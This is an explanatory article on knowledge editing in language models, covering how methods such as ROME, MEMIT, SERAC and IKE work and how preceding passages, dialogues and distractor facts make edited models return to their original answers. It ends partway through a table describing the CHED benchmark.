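# Edited facts undone by preceding context and distractor passages

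## How facts are edited and how a return to the original answer is counted

Knowledge editing changes a particular fact in a trained language model without retraining the whole model. Language models learn facts from their training text, and some of those facts are wrong or go out of date. Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have built methods that replace one fact, or a few thousand, and are meant to leave everything else unchanged. Researchers usually test such a method by prompting the edited model for the fact and checking its answer.

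An edit can pass that check and still fail when other text precedes the prompt. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*. Before the edit, a model completes "Tim Cook, who works for" with "Apple". After the edit, it completes the same words with "Amazon". But when the question "Who's in charge of developing the iPhone?" is placed before the prompt, the edited model returns to "Apple". The two tests after the edit use the same parameters, the numbers that training sets and that the edit changed, and differ only in the preceding text.

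Researchers in this field write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. In "Tim Cook works for Apple", the subject is Tim Cook, the relation is "works for" and the object is Apple. The original answer, *o*, is the object the model gave before the edit (Apple), and the new answer, *o\**, is the object it should give after the edit (Amazon). A prefix is any text that comes before the prompt.

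Most edits in these experiments deliberately replace a true fact with a false one. The most common test set, CounterFact, has 21,919 records, each pairing a true fact with a false replacement to which an unedited model assigns a low probability. If the edited model gives the false answer, the edit is therefore probably the cause.

### How ROME rewrites one fact

Much of the research on prefixes concerns two editors, ROME and MEMIT. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced both ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, and CounterFact.

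The method depends on how a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, handles text. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a long vector of numbers, and two components add to it. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small two-layer network, works on one token at a time. Attention brings in information from other tokens, but in these models only from earlier ones. The hidden state at "Cook" can therefore depend on an iPhone question that came earlier, but not on the words "who works for", which come later.

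To find out where a model recalls a fact, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) three times on each of 1,000 factual statements. The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored a single hidden state to its value from the first run. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. When they restored MLPs and attention separately, the MLPs at that token accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall the fact as the model processes the subject's last token.

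ROME edits the second weight matrix, *W*, of one such MLP, treating it as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is the vector that enters *W* at the subject's last token, and the value is the vector that comes out, which carries the information retrieved about the subject. An edit takes three steps.

The first step is to find the key for Tim Cook. The vector at "Cook" shifts with whatever text precedes it, so ROME averages over many short texts that end in the subject:

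$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here *s* is the subject, each $x_j$ is a random prefix, and $k(\cdot)$ is the vector read at the last subject token. Meng and colleagues had the model generate 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens. ROME's design therefore makes some allowance for preceding text, but only for short, random text.

The second step is to find a value that produces the new answer. ROME puts a trial vector *z* in place of the MLP's output at "Cook" and adjusts it to minimise

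$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

where $P_z$ stands for the model's probabilities with *z* in place. The first term becomes small when the model gives "Amazon" after the prompt *p*, again with random prefixes in front. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. It holds the predictions for a neutral prompt *p′*, "Tim Cook is a", close to what they were, so that the edit changes Cook's employer and not what kind of thing Cook is. The best *z* becomes the value $v_*$. No weight has changed yet.

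The third step writes the pair into the matrix:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The matrix *C* summarises which keys are common in ordinary text, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia. When $\hat{W}$ is multiplied by $k_*$, the added term contributes exactly $v_* - Wk_*$, so the output is $v_*$. Of all the matrices that give this output, $\hat{W}$ least disturbs the other stored pairs. The added term is the product of two vectors, a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name. The result is exact only for the key $k_*$, and a key that partly matches it receives only part of the correction.

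ROME did very well on prompts close to the edited one. Across 7,500 CounterFact records in GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the true one in 100.0 percent of cases, and in 96.4 percent on paraphrased prompts. At least some of the paraphrased prompts came after other text. In the two records that Park and colleagues print in full, that text is unrelated to the edited fact; in one, a sentence about Mahatma Gandhi precedes a question about a metal band.

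### MEMIT and other editors

ROME edits one fact at a time. When researchers applied it repeatedly to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it performed well up to 10 facts and began to degrade at 32. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues built MEMIT to write thousands of facts in one batch (*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, 2022).

MEMIT keeps the idea of keys and values but spreads the change over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. For each fact, it first computes a target hidden state at the last of these layers that would make the model give the new answer. It optimises this target over prompts with random prefixes, much as ROME does. It then updates the layers from lowest to highest. Layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap between the current hidden state and the target, layer 4 closes a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. MEMIT measures the hidden states again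 after each update, because changing a lower layer alters what the higher layers receive.

Within a layer, the update for a whole batch of facts is

$$\Delta = R K_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the new facts, averaged over prefixes as in ROME. $R$ holds the difference between the values these keys should produce and the values they produce now. $C_0$ represents the keys already in the layer, multiplied by a weight that sets how strongly MEMIT protects old associations. The solution is a least-squares compromise, so each new key produces a value near the intended one but not necessarily equal to it, whereas ROME's single key produces its intended value exactly. The compromise helps with large batches. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the true one in 98.9 percent of cases with MEMIT, against 50.2 percent with repeated use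 of ROME.

Different studies use the name MEMIT for somewhat different procedures. In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) edited layers 4 to 8 of Llama-2-7B and made one edit per run in their main experiments. Park and colleagues made 1,000 edits and, after searching for the best setting, changed only layer 3 of Llama-3-8B, so their edits were not spread across several layers. The MEMIT scores from the two studies therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

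Six other editors appear in the experiments on prefixes:

- MEND trains a second network to turn the gradient for a new fact (the direction in which ordinary training would push the weights) into a weight change.
- SERAC leaves the model's weights alone, stores edits in an external memory, and uses a classifier to send each query either to the original model or to a separate model that handles the edited facts.
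- IKE edits in context: it states the new fact in the prompt along with worked examples, and the parameters stay as they were.
- PMET is a successor to MEMIT that, as Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, describe it, refines how the change is allotted.
- EMMET makes many edits at once under an equality constraint, the kind of exact condition that ROME imposes on a single fact.
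- AlphaEdit confines the edit to a null space, the set of vectors that a given matrix sends to zero.

### Four scoring rules

Both papers by Meng and colleagues count an edit as a success if the model assigns more probability to the new answer than to the true one. This test takes little compute, but it is weak, because a model can give "Amazon" more probability than "Apple" and still complete the sentence with something else. Even before any edit, GPT-J passed the test on 16.3 percent of the CounterFact records in the ROME experiments.

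Later studies of prefixes mostly read what the model writes, and they do so in different ways.

Ma and colleagues measure accuracy as the share of outputs whose first sentence contains the new answer, ignoring spaces, punctuation and capitalization. They measure reversion as the share of outputs that contain the original answer. For reversion, they discard anything after phrases such as "instead of" or "not", so that "Amazon, not Apple" does not count as a return to Apple.

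Park and colleagues combine the two conditions, counting an edit as successful only if the new answer appears in the output of up to 50 tokens and the original answer does not. They chose this rule partly because a higher probability for the new answer does not guarantee that the model produces it, and partly because a model may start with the new answer and then return to the original one.

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, approach the matter from the other side and score the return itself. One of their measures is the share of cases in which the model's prediction equals the original answer. The other is the share in which the original answer is more probable than the new one. The second is the older probability comparison turned round and applied after a prefix. (Their appendix prints the formula for ordinary editing success with the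 symbols for the two answers exchanged; the description of the measure only makes sense the other way about.)

The choice of scoring rule can decide whether a method seems to work. Park and colleagues scored the same 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in two ways, with no prefix. MEND's success rate was 51.5 percent by the probability comparison but 1.8 percent by their own rule, and IKE's dropped from 68.8 to 0.4 percent. On zsRE, a test set of questions, EMMET's dropped from 57.7 to 0.1 percent.

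IKE also shows how hard it is to compare figures across studies. Ma and colleagues report 99.7 percent accuracy for it on a bare prompt. Their scoring rule is more lenient, but they also used an older model and made one edit at a time, and the published figures don't show how much each difference contributes.

### One output under the four rules

One output that Park and colleagues print shows where the rules give different results. The edit changes Jalil Lespert's mother tongue from French to Dutch. Given the prompt "The mother tongue of Jalil Lespert is", with no prefix, the edited model answers "Dutch". The output then describes Lespert as fluent in English, with "a good understanding of French and German", and includes a made-up engineering degree from Antwerp.

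| Rule | Lespert output |
|---|---|
| The new answer appears in the output; a separate count covers the original | Success. "French" registers in the second count only if that count extends past the first sentence |
| The new answer appears and the original is absent within 50 tokens | Failure |
| The prediction equals the original answer | No: the prediction is "Dutch" |
| The original answer is more probable than the new one | Almost certainly no |

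Ma and colleagues state that they keep only the first sentence of the output when they score success, but they do not make clear whether they do the same when they look for the original answer. If they don't, the Lespert output in the first row counts as a success in one column of their results and a reversion in the other, rather than only as a success.

The last row is an inference, since Park and colleagues give no probabilities for this example. If the model chose its most probable word at each step, "Dutch" must have been more probable than "French" at the start of the answer, but if it sampled from the likely words, "Dutch" could have been less probable.

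The output fails one rule, but this is weak evidence that the edit was lost, since someone whose mother tongue is Dutch may well understand French. The strict rule searches for a string regardless of what the surrounding sentence asserts. The result also depends on how much of the answer is checked. In a separate comparison of speaker roles, Park and colleagues checked only the first 10 tokens. The Lespert edit would pass under that version of the rule because "French" is the thirteenth word of the answer.

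Other outputs in the same set better justify a strict rule. One edit changes the continent of Melilla, a Spanish city on the North African coast, from Africa to Europe. The edited model begins with "Europe" but, in the same sentence, places the city in the northernmost part of Africa. A rule that checked only the opening word would miss this contradiction. The 50-token rule reasonably scores the output as a failure. The rule of Ma and colleagues counts it as both a success and a reversion, wherever they cut off the output, because both continents appear in the first sentence.

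If the first-sentence cut applies to both counts, the rule of Ma and colleagues separates the Lespert case from the Melilla case, but only because "French" appears in the second sentence of one output and "Africa" in the first sentence of the other. None of the four rules tests what the text asserts about the fact. The strict rule probably overstates failure somewhat, and the lenient one overstates success. Comparisons within one study, where the same rule applies with and without a prefix, are safer than comparisons across studies. However, a prefix that makes the model mention the original answer more often could still inflate failures under the strict rule.

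### Edit failure and reversion

An edit failure is any output that does not count as the new answer under a study's rule. A reversion is an edit failure in which the model gives the original answer. If the edited model completes the Tim Cook prompt with "Apple", that is a reversion. If it answers "Google", or makes a remark about Cook's career that names no employer, that is an edit failure but not a reversion.

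The distinction matters because a return to the original answer suggests that the old association is still in the model and that the prefix helped it override the new one. A wrong third answer, or no answer, could mean only that the prefix weakened the new association or led the model to another subject.

A large share of failed edits may not be returns to the original answer. Ma and colleagues placed an encyclopedia passage about the subject before the prompt. A Llama-2-7B model edited with ROME then gave the new answer in 55.7 percent of cases, and the original answer appeared in 26.3 percent. So 44.3 percent of the edits failed, and at least 18 percent of all outputs contained neither answer.

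Their reversion count also isn't limited to failures, because some outputs contain both answers. With IKE and a fill-in-the-blank question, the new answer appeared in 97.8 percent of outputs and the original in 16.8 percent. These add up to 114.6 percent, so at least 14.6 percent of outputs contained both. The count is therefore an upper limit on reversion in the narrow sense.

The success rates of Park and colleagues are less informative about reversions. Subtracting a success rate from 100 gives the failure rate, which combines true reversions, third answers and cases like Lespert's. A lower success rate after a prefix therefore shows that the edit has become less reliable, but not how often the original answer came back.

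Of the four rules, checking whether the model predicts the original answer comes closest to measuring reversion directly. Checking whether the original answer is more probable than the new one is looser and can give a much higher rate. In one test, Xie and colleagues used cases they had selected because a prefix had already brought the original answer back. A Qwen2.5-7B model edited with ROME predicted the original answer in 39.5 percent of these cases, but the original was more probable than the new answer in 65.8 percent. So in at least a quarter of the cases, the original answer was more probable than the new one but the model predicted neither.

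The "original" answers in CounterFact come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and a given model may never have known them. When Ma and colleagues gave an unedited Llama-2-7B the bare prompts, it produced the listed true answer for only 31.8 percent of the records. With an instruction and examples of the expected format, the share rose to 57.0 percent. For many records, then, it is doubtful that the model had an original answer to return to. When the listed answer appears after an edit, it may come from the prefix, or from a weak memory that the bare prompt did not bring out.

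Xie and colleagues kept only facts that the unedited model got right when it took its most probable word at each step. Park and colleagues kept nearly all of CounterFact for their benchmark, dropping only the 137 records for which they had found no related entities. The failure rates on their benchmark therefore cover a broader set of facts, including some that the model did not reliably get right before it was edited.

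## Encyclopedia passages and dialogue placed before the question

Ma and colleagues ran an early systematic test of how longer text affects an edit. They used the chat versions of Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, made one edit at a time, and took 2,000 test records each from CounterFact and zsRE. Their main comparison, on CounterFact with the smaller model, covers six editors: ROME, MEMIT, MEND, SERAC, IKE and KN (Knowledge Neurons), which looks for individual neurons that contribute to a fact and changes only those. On prompts without added text, KN almost never produced the new answer, and MEND produced it only 55.6 percent of the time. The other four succeeded on at least 99.7 percent of these prompts, so when they fail after a passage, the added text is almost certainly the cause.

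### The added text and the questions

One of the edits changes the language of the Dehkhoda Dictionary, a large Iranian reference work, from Persian to Russian. The bare prompt is "The language of Dehkhoda Dictionary is". Ma and colleagues put four kinds of text in front of such prompts:

- Related passage: the subject's Wikipedia profile, with the original answer deleted.
- Noisy passage: the same profile, with the profile of a random other subject before it. For the dictionary, this was Manuel Roxas, a president of the Philippines.
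- Simulated dialogue: a conversation about the subject that a language model wrote from the Wikipedia profile. It has three to five turns, each with about 20 words from the user and 60 from the assistant, or 240 to 400 words in all.
- Noisy dialogue: the same conversation with a clip from MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about hotel bookings and similar tasks, inserted at a random turn.

They give the length of the passages only loosely, as about 300 words, and don't say whether that includes the random profile.

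Deleting the original answer from a passage leaves the clues to it in place. The dictionary's profile no longer contains the word "Persian", but it still names Tehran University Press and the compiler, Ali-Akbar Dehkhoda. Someone who had never heard of the dictionary could guess its language from those names. If the edited model answers "Persian", the test can't show whether it recalled the old fact or inferred the language from the passage.

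No condition used unrelated text alone. Both noisy versions kept the related text, which was closest to the question in the noisy passage.

The question came in three forms. The first was the direct prompt. For the second, Vicuna-33B, another chat model, expanded the prompt into a longer sentence with a blank for the answer. A worked example about the guitarist Tony Iommi showed the format. The third form replaced the subject with a pronoun, as in "The language of it is".

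### Accuracy after passages and dialogue

The table shows the results for the direct prompt on CounterFact with the 7B model. The first number in each cell is the percentage of outputs that contain the new answer, and the second is the percentage that contain the original.

| Editor | No added text | Related passage | Noisy passage | Simulated dialogue | Noisy dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
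| ROME | 99.9 / – | 55.7 / 26.3 | 51.7 / 20.8 | 56.7 / 20.0 | 58.1 / 18.0 |
| MEMIT | 99.9 / – | 81.2 / 14.5 | 79.9 / 12.0 | 81.6 / 9.7 | 80.5 / 8.3 |
| SERAC | 100.0 / – | 70.9 / 9.8 | 42.2 / 13.9 | 69.8 / 9.5 | 48.8 / 11.2 |
| IKE | 99.7 / – | 93.2 / 8.2 | 98.3 / 5.0 | 93.6 / 7.4 | 93.4 / 6.7 |

For the two weight editors, ROME and MEMIT, related text before the question causes most of the loss. ROME drops by 44 points and MEMIT by 19, with little difference between articles and dialogues. Adding unrelated text lowers ROME's score by another four points in the passage test but not in the dialogue test. For both editors, the original answer appears less often with the unrelated text added. This suggests that the subject matter of the text does more harm than its length, though a test with unrelated text alone would be better evidence.

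On the 13B model, MEMIT and ROME score about the same after the related passage, although MEMIT appears much more robust here. There, MEMIT falls from 85.8 percent on the bare prompt to 55.9, and ROME falls from 99.9 to 53.9.

The losses on zsRE are larger. With the 7B model, ROME falls from 95.9 to 20.9 percent when the related passage comes before the question, and the original answer appears in 19.7 percent of outputs. MEMIT falls from 92.5 to 40.3 percent, with the original answer in 12.3 percent of outputs.

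In an appendix, Ma and colleagues report smaller drops for GPT-J edited with facts from MQuAKE-T, which really did change between 2021 and 2023. After a related passage, ROME fell from 100 percent to 84.4 and MEMIT from 100 to 80.2. The passages themselves may have helped the edits. They came from Wikipedia, and the procedure deleted only the original answer, so an up-to-date page might well have contained the new one. The smaller drops are therefore weak evidence that true updates hold better than invented ones.

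The CounterFact figures may also be optimistic because the facts are obscure. Many of the subjects get only hundreds of Wikipedia views a month, while many entities in ordinary question-answering sets get tens of thousands. On paraphrased prompts, ROME's accuracy for the most-viewed subjects was about 14 points below its average. Ma and colleagues did not repeat this comparison with preceding passages, so it's unclear how much worse the results in the table would be for famous people and places.

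### How often the original answer came back

In many of these failures, the model gave neither the new answer nor the original. On zsRE after the related passage, at least 59 percent of ROME's outputs contained neither. After the simulated dialogue, 15.1 percent of outputs contained the new answer and 0.8 percent the original, so at least 84 percent contained neither.

The form of the question probably explains part of that last figure. When the same dialogue came before a fill-in-the-blank question, the original answer appeared in 14.5 percent of outputs, although accuracy was about as low as before. The blank and the worked example push the model toward a short answer. Without them, the model may have continued the dialogue instead.

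Related text does seem to bring the original answer back, though, and the best evidence is a comparison with paraphrases. When ROME was tested on CounterFact's paraphrased prompts with no passage, 25.3 percent of the edits failed, but the original answer appeared in only 2.2 percent of outputs. After the related passage, 44.3 percent failed and the original answer appeared in 26.3 percent. Failures rose by three quarters, while appearances of the original answer rose twelvefold. If the passage only made the question harder, we would expect the two to rise by more similar proportions.

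Judging whether 26.3 percent is high requires knowing how often an unedited model gives the original answer after the same passage, but Ma and colleagues tested the unedited model only without passages. The closest substitute in their results is KN, which changed the model's answers so rarely that its outputs should resemble those of an unedited model. With KN, the original answer appeared in 50.8 percent of outputs after the related passage. Compared with that rate, ROME still suppressed about half of the original answers that the passage would otherwise have produced, and MEMIT about 70 percent. These are rough estimates because KN does alter some neurons.

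Ma and colleagues conclude that the original memories are "not erased but suppressed" by the new ones. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) later supports this with evidence from inside the model, reporting that blocking a small shared set of weights can recover original facts across many edits. The passage results are also consistent with suppression, but they are weaker evidence than they look because the passages contain clues to the original answer. A passage about a Tehran publisher would make "Persian" a likely answer even if the edit had completely erased the old fact.

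### Pronouns, blanks and a fine-tuned comparison

Adding a passage and changing the question lowered accuracy more than adding the passage alone. After the related passage, ROME's accuracy was 24.7 percent on fill-in-the-blank questions and 21.3 percent on pronoun questions. MEMIT scored 43.9 and 39.6 percent. The fill-in-the-blank format accounts for some of the drop, since ROME scored only 66.7 percent on those questions without a passage.

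The pronoun result makes sense because ROME's edit takes effect at the last token of the subject's name. If the question uses "it" instead, the name appears only in the passage, and the corrected value has to reach the answer from there.

A follow-up experiment on 1,000 records partly supports this explanation. Ma and colleagues had another language model, GLM-4, restate the question as a plain prompt containing the subject's name, then gave the edited model the original text followed by the restatement. Accuracy on pronoun questions rose from 21.0 to 67.0 percent. Accuracy also rose on direct prompts, which already contained the name, from 55.6 to 74.0 percent. The restatement therefore helps in general, but far more when the name was missing.

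In the appendix, Ma and colleagues also include ordinary fine-tuning for comparison, and it does surprisingly well. In the better of two versions, they trained one layer of the 7B model for 25 steps on each new fact. Accuracy was 100 percent on the bare prompt, 90.6 percent after the related passage and 85.7 percent when the question also used a pronoun. ROME scored about 21 percent in that last condition. Changing weights therefore does not have to cause such a large loss of accuracy after a passage.

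However, the fine-tuning table doesn't report what happened to other facts, so a model that learned to answer "Russian" to nearly any question about a language would do very well on it. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) gives some reason to worry about this. It fine-tuned the same layer of Llama-2-7B and reported a score of 0.44 for leaving unrelated facts alone, against 0.91 for ROME. Its fine-tuning also made fewer than half of the intended edits, so it may have been closer to the weaker of the two versions.

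### Why SERAC and IKE behave differently

SERAC and IKE do not change the model's weights, so a damaged or overridden weight change cannot cause their failures.

SERAC fails mainly when its classifier misses a question about an edit and sends it to the unedited model, which tends to give the original answer. The classifier was fairly reliable after the related passage, where accuracy was 70.9 percent, but unreliable after the noisy one, where accuracy was 42.2 percent. It almost never recognised fill-in-the-blank questions, for which accuracy was 1.4 percent even with no passage.

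The routing is especially clear on the pronoun questions. After the related passage, SERAC gave the new answer in 5.3 percent of outputs and the original in 43.4 percent, close to KN's 43.3 percent for the original. SERAC was apparently sending nearly all of these questions to the unedited model. The two methods' figures are much further apart on fill-in-the-blank questions (26.5 percent against 40.6), so routing may not fully explain those results. Ma and colleagues think a perfect classifier could bring SERAC up to IKE's level.

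The classifier can err in the other direction too. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* that SERAC kept its previous answers to 89.3 percent of questions about neighbouring subjects, but to only 33.1 percent of unrelated questions about the edited subject itself. They attribute this to the classifier relying too heavily on the subject's name. After an unrelated edit about Tim Cook, a question about his birthplace would go to the small model that handles edits, which knows much less than the main one.

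With IKE, the new answer is in the prompt, so the model can still copy it when a passage about the subject follows. On CounterFact, accuracy on the direct prompt never fell below 93 percent. But accuracy on zsRE dropped from 98.5 to 73.5 percent after the noisy passage, and to 33.0 percent when a fill-in-the-blank question followed that passage.

The test is also easier for IKE than real use would be, because the experimenters put the right stored fact in the prompt. A working system with a thousand stored edits has to search for that fact, and will often retrieve ones unrelated to the question.

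### A new fact among other facts

Chen and colleagues studied that problem with 1,024 CounterFact edits stored as sentences. For each question, a search model retrieved the five most similar sentences, which they call notes, and placed them before the question. The answering model was FLAN-T5-XL, which Google had trained to follow instructions.

When the model answered immediately with the notes in its context, it gave the new answer to 98.4 percent of questions about edited facts, so the extra notes had little effect on the edits. But on questions unrelated to any edit, only 24.5 percent of its answers stayed the same as before, because the irrelevant notes affected them.

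EREN adds a step in which the model first reads the notes and may reply that they don't answer the question. If so, it tries again without them. This raised the share of unchanged answers from 24.5 to 96.8 percent and lowered accuracy on the edited facts by only 1.5 points. The method depends on instruction training, since a T5 model without it scored about half as well overall, mostly because irrelevant notes changed its answers.

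Retrieving fewer notes changes fewer unrelated answers, but some questions need several notes. In a test with questions that combine facts, success rose from 38.9 percent with the fewest notes to 70.7 percent with the most, while the share of unrelated answers that stayed the same fell from 95.7 to 89.1 percent.

Wu, Ding and colleagues ran a harder version of the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model than FLAN-T5, in *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025). Each of their 3,000 questions requires a chain of two to four facts, at least one of which is edited. The prompt contains the question's edited facts and some distractors, which are other edited facts that a search model scored as similar. For example, one prompt contains the edited fact that NASA makes the Volkswagen Caddy, along with the distractors that SpaceX made the Ford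 Taunus V4 engine and the Tu-2.

The paper reports results with no distractors, "2 distractors" and "4 distractors", but describes the amounts inconsistently. The main text gives one or two distractors for each fact the question needs, while a figure caption gives two or four. The labels are best read as light and heavy distraction.

| Method | Questions with two facts, none → heavy | Questions with four facts, none → heavy |
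|---|---|---|
| EditCoT | 76.4 → 54.7 | 67.5 → 30.1 |
| RAE | 88.9 → 85.3 | 76.3 → 60.2 |
| Reason-KE | 97.0 → 96.7 | 95.6 → 81.1 |

EditCoT revises the model's chain of reasoning to fit the retrieved facts, and RAE searches a graph of facts and prunes those that look irrelevant. Reason-KE, which Wu and colleagues propose, trains the model to write out four steps: restate the supplied facts, judge which are relevant, apply or ignore them, and reason to the answer. In the same comparison, distractors barely lowered ROME's score, but only because it was already low, at 12.0 percent on the two-fact questions without distractors.

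Reason-KE's resistance to distractors seems to come from learning to write out the reasoning steps, and only slightly from practice with distractors. Without distractors, a model trained only on the final answers scored 92.0 percent, close to the full version's 93.8. Under heavy distraction, the answer-only model fell to 38.4 percent, while the full version scored 87.5 and a version trained without the distractor examples scored 86.2.

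The score records only whether the final answer is exactly right, so it doesn't measure reversion. A wrong answer could come from a distractor, the model's old knowledge or a mistake in the reasoning chain.

In the follow-up study, *Reason-KE++*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025) rewarded the model for correct intermediate steps and raised average accuracy from 90.2 to 95.5 percent. They argue that the earlier method let the model's prior knowledge override the supplied facts. They illustrate this with the Caddy question, which asks where the manufacturer has its headquarters. The earlier model answered "Houston". This is a poor example of an edit being overridden, because the model had used the edited fact and named NASA as the manufacturer. Its error was about an unedited fact, the location of NASA's headquarters, which are in Washington.

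Extra context may still bring old answers back. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that too many worked examples of facts that should stay the same can make a model revert to its outdated memory.

### Fifty conversations with GPT-4

The dialogues in the main test were fixed scripts, and the edited model responded only at the end. In a smaller study, Ma and colleagues used MEMIT to make 50 successful counterfactual edits to the 7B chat model, then had it converse with GPT-4, which played the user for up to five rounds. GPT-4 first checked that the model gave the new answer, then asked about related matters without naming the old or new answer, and finally returned to the edited fact. Human annotators read the transcripts.

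In 19 of the 50 conversations (38 percent), the model first gave the new answer and later returned to the original. In another 22 percent, it retracted the new answer and settled on neither. One edit made Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*, a novel by Stephen King. When the conversation turned to Dawkins's profession, the model described him as a biologist and then contradicted itself about the book. The annotators also found obvious fabrications in 78 percent of the conversations, including a claim that the United Kingdom borders China.

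With only 50 conversations, a 95 percent confidence interval for the reversion rate runs from about 26 to 52 percent. The bigger problem is that the cause of the reversions is unclear. GPT-4 had been told about the edit and instructed to find out whether the model was confused, so it could adapt its questions to any weakness it found. The model's own replies also became part of the text before the next question, so one strange reply could lead to another. The last question may even have included the original answer. In the sample instructions, the edit changes Michael Jordan from a basketball player to a baseball player, and GPT-4 is told to finish by asking whether he was a basketball player or a baseball player.

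The study also lacks a proper comparison group. Ma and colleagues print one conversation in which the unedited model keeps naming the true author of *Misery*, but they don't report how often an unedited model changes its answer under the same questioning. They also didn't test conversations about unrelated topics. The study shows that an edit can pass the usual check and then fail within five rounds of a probing conversation, but not whether the related topics, the pressure or the model's own earlier statements caused the failure.

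### Newer models and retrieved documents

No one seems to have repeated the passage and dialogue tests directly on newer models. Park and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, but with their own new prefixes. Cao and colleagues reused only two prompts that challenge the model's answer, on Llama-2-7B and the still older GPT-2 XL. On Llama-2, ROME's edits survived one of these challenges in 3 percent of cases and the other in 41 percent.

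One result suggests that newer models have the same weakness. In *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) used ROME to change the views that models attribute to politicians. After one edit, Mistral-7B answered that Kamala Harris supports an absolute right to gun ownership, then called this "a bit misleading" and described her work for gun control. The contradiction came without any user pushback, after only the model's own opening sentence.

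Retrieved documents are probably the most common kind of long prefix, since many systems search for documents and put them before the user's question. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B with three competing documents before each question: one correct, one out of date and one deliberately misleading. The questions were about facts that had not been edited. The model answered 59.2 percent of them correctly before any edits and 45.4 percent after 1,000 edits with MEMIT.

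General damage to the model doesn't seem to explain the drop. MEMIT lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, only from 62.8 to 60.5 percent. Anand also measured how strongly the model preferred its remembered answer to a rival answer in a document, for 174 unedited facts. This preference varied widely from fact to fact before editing, but when the document made a false claim, MEMIT reduced the spread to 62 percent of its original size. Random changes to the weights reduced the spread much less, even though they lowered the MMLU score slightly more. The edited model had become worse at distinguishing when to rely on its memory rather than the document.

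The retrieval test is harsher than ordinary use because it supplies a correct, a stale and a misleading document every time, which a normal search rarely does. But it complicates repeating the passage experiments after many edits. If the model then gets an edited fact wrong after reading a retrieved document, the old association may have returned, or the model may have become worse at judging documents in general. Ma and colleagues largely avoided this ambiguity by making only one edit per run.

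## CHED, a benchmark built from sentences about related entities

When an edit fails after a Wikipedia profile, the profile's many sentences make it hard to tell which part caused the failure. Park and colleagues' benchmark, CHED (Contextual Hop Editing Dataset), puts just one short sentence before the prompt and varies what that sentence is about. About half of its sentences are meant to mention something connected with the edit's subject or one of the two answers, as the iPhone is connected with Apple, without naming the subject or either answer.

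### From Wikidata links to sentences

CHED starts from CounterFact. For each record, Park and colleagues collected every entity that Wikidata links directly to the subject, the original answer or the new answer, whatever the relation. They call these entities "hop words" because each is one hop away. They found 13.2 million, and 4.3 million remained after they removed any that already appeared in the fact or consisted only of symbols, numbers or addresses. They also dropped the few records that had no hop words, which left 21,782 facts in the benchmark.

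Most of the 4.3 million are repeats, with only 117,894 distinct hop words, and the most common ones give little information about any particular fact. The most frequent, a Russian encyclopedia called the *Brockhaus and Efron Encyclopedic Dictionary*, appears more than 30,000 times, and "English" appears 10,664 times. "Magic Johnson" appears only once but points much more clearly to Michael Jordan. Park and colleagues therefore preferred rare words. For each term of a fact, they took the ten rarest hop words and kept the five closest in meaning to that term, as measured with vectors from BERT, an older language model.

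Park and colleagues tested six rules on MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, looking for the one that lowered the success rate most, and settled on this one. The choice made little difference. After sentences about entities related to the original answer, MEMIT's success rate was 69.1 percent with the chosen rule and 71.7 percent with hop words picked at random. Avoiding the most common words seems to matter more. In another trial, the success rate was 88.0 percent after sentences built from the original answer's most frequent hop words, and 72.7 percent after sentences built from its rarest. So they tuned CHED to be hard for one editor on one model, but the rules scored so closely that the tuning can't explain much of the results.

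GPT-4o mini then wrote a sentence for each selected word. Park and colleagues instructed it to use at most 20 words, lead smoothly into the prompt, and leave out the subject and both answers. They checked that the sentences left these terms out, but allowed an answer that was part of the hop word itself. If the answer is "football", for example, a sentence about "WikiProject Football" could stay. Some related-entity sentences therefore contain the original or the new answer, and they don't report how many.

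CHED contains 314,385 sentences about related entities, with an average length of about 14 tokens. Nearly every fact has five sentences about entities related to the original answer and five about entities related to the new one. Subjects tend to have fewer links in Wikidata, and about a fifth of the facts have fewer than five subject-related sentences. Another 326,730 sentences name the subject, the original answer or the new answer, with five of each per fact.

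### One edit with six prefixes

One of the edits changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer. The prompt is "Michael Jordan is a professional", and Park and colleagues print one example of each kind of prefix:

| What the prefix mentions | Word | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | Michael Jordan | "Michael Jordan is often regarded as the greatest player in sports history." |
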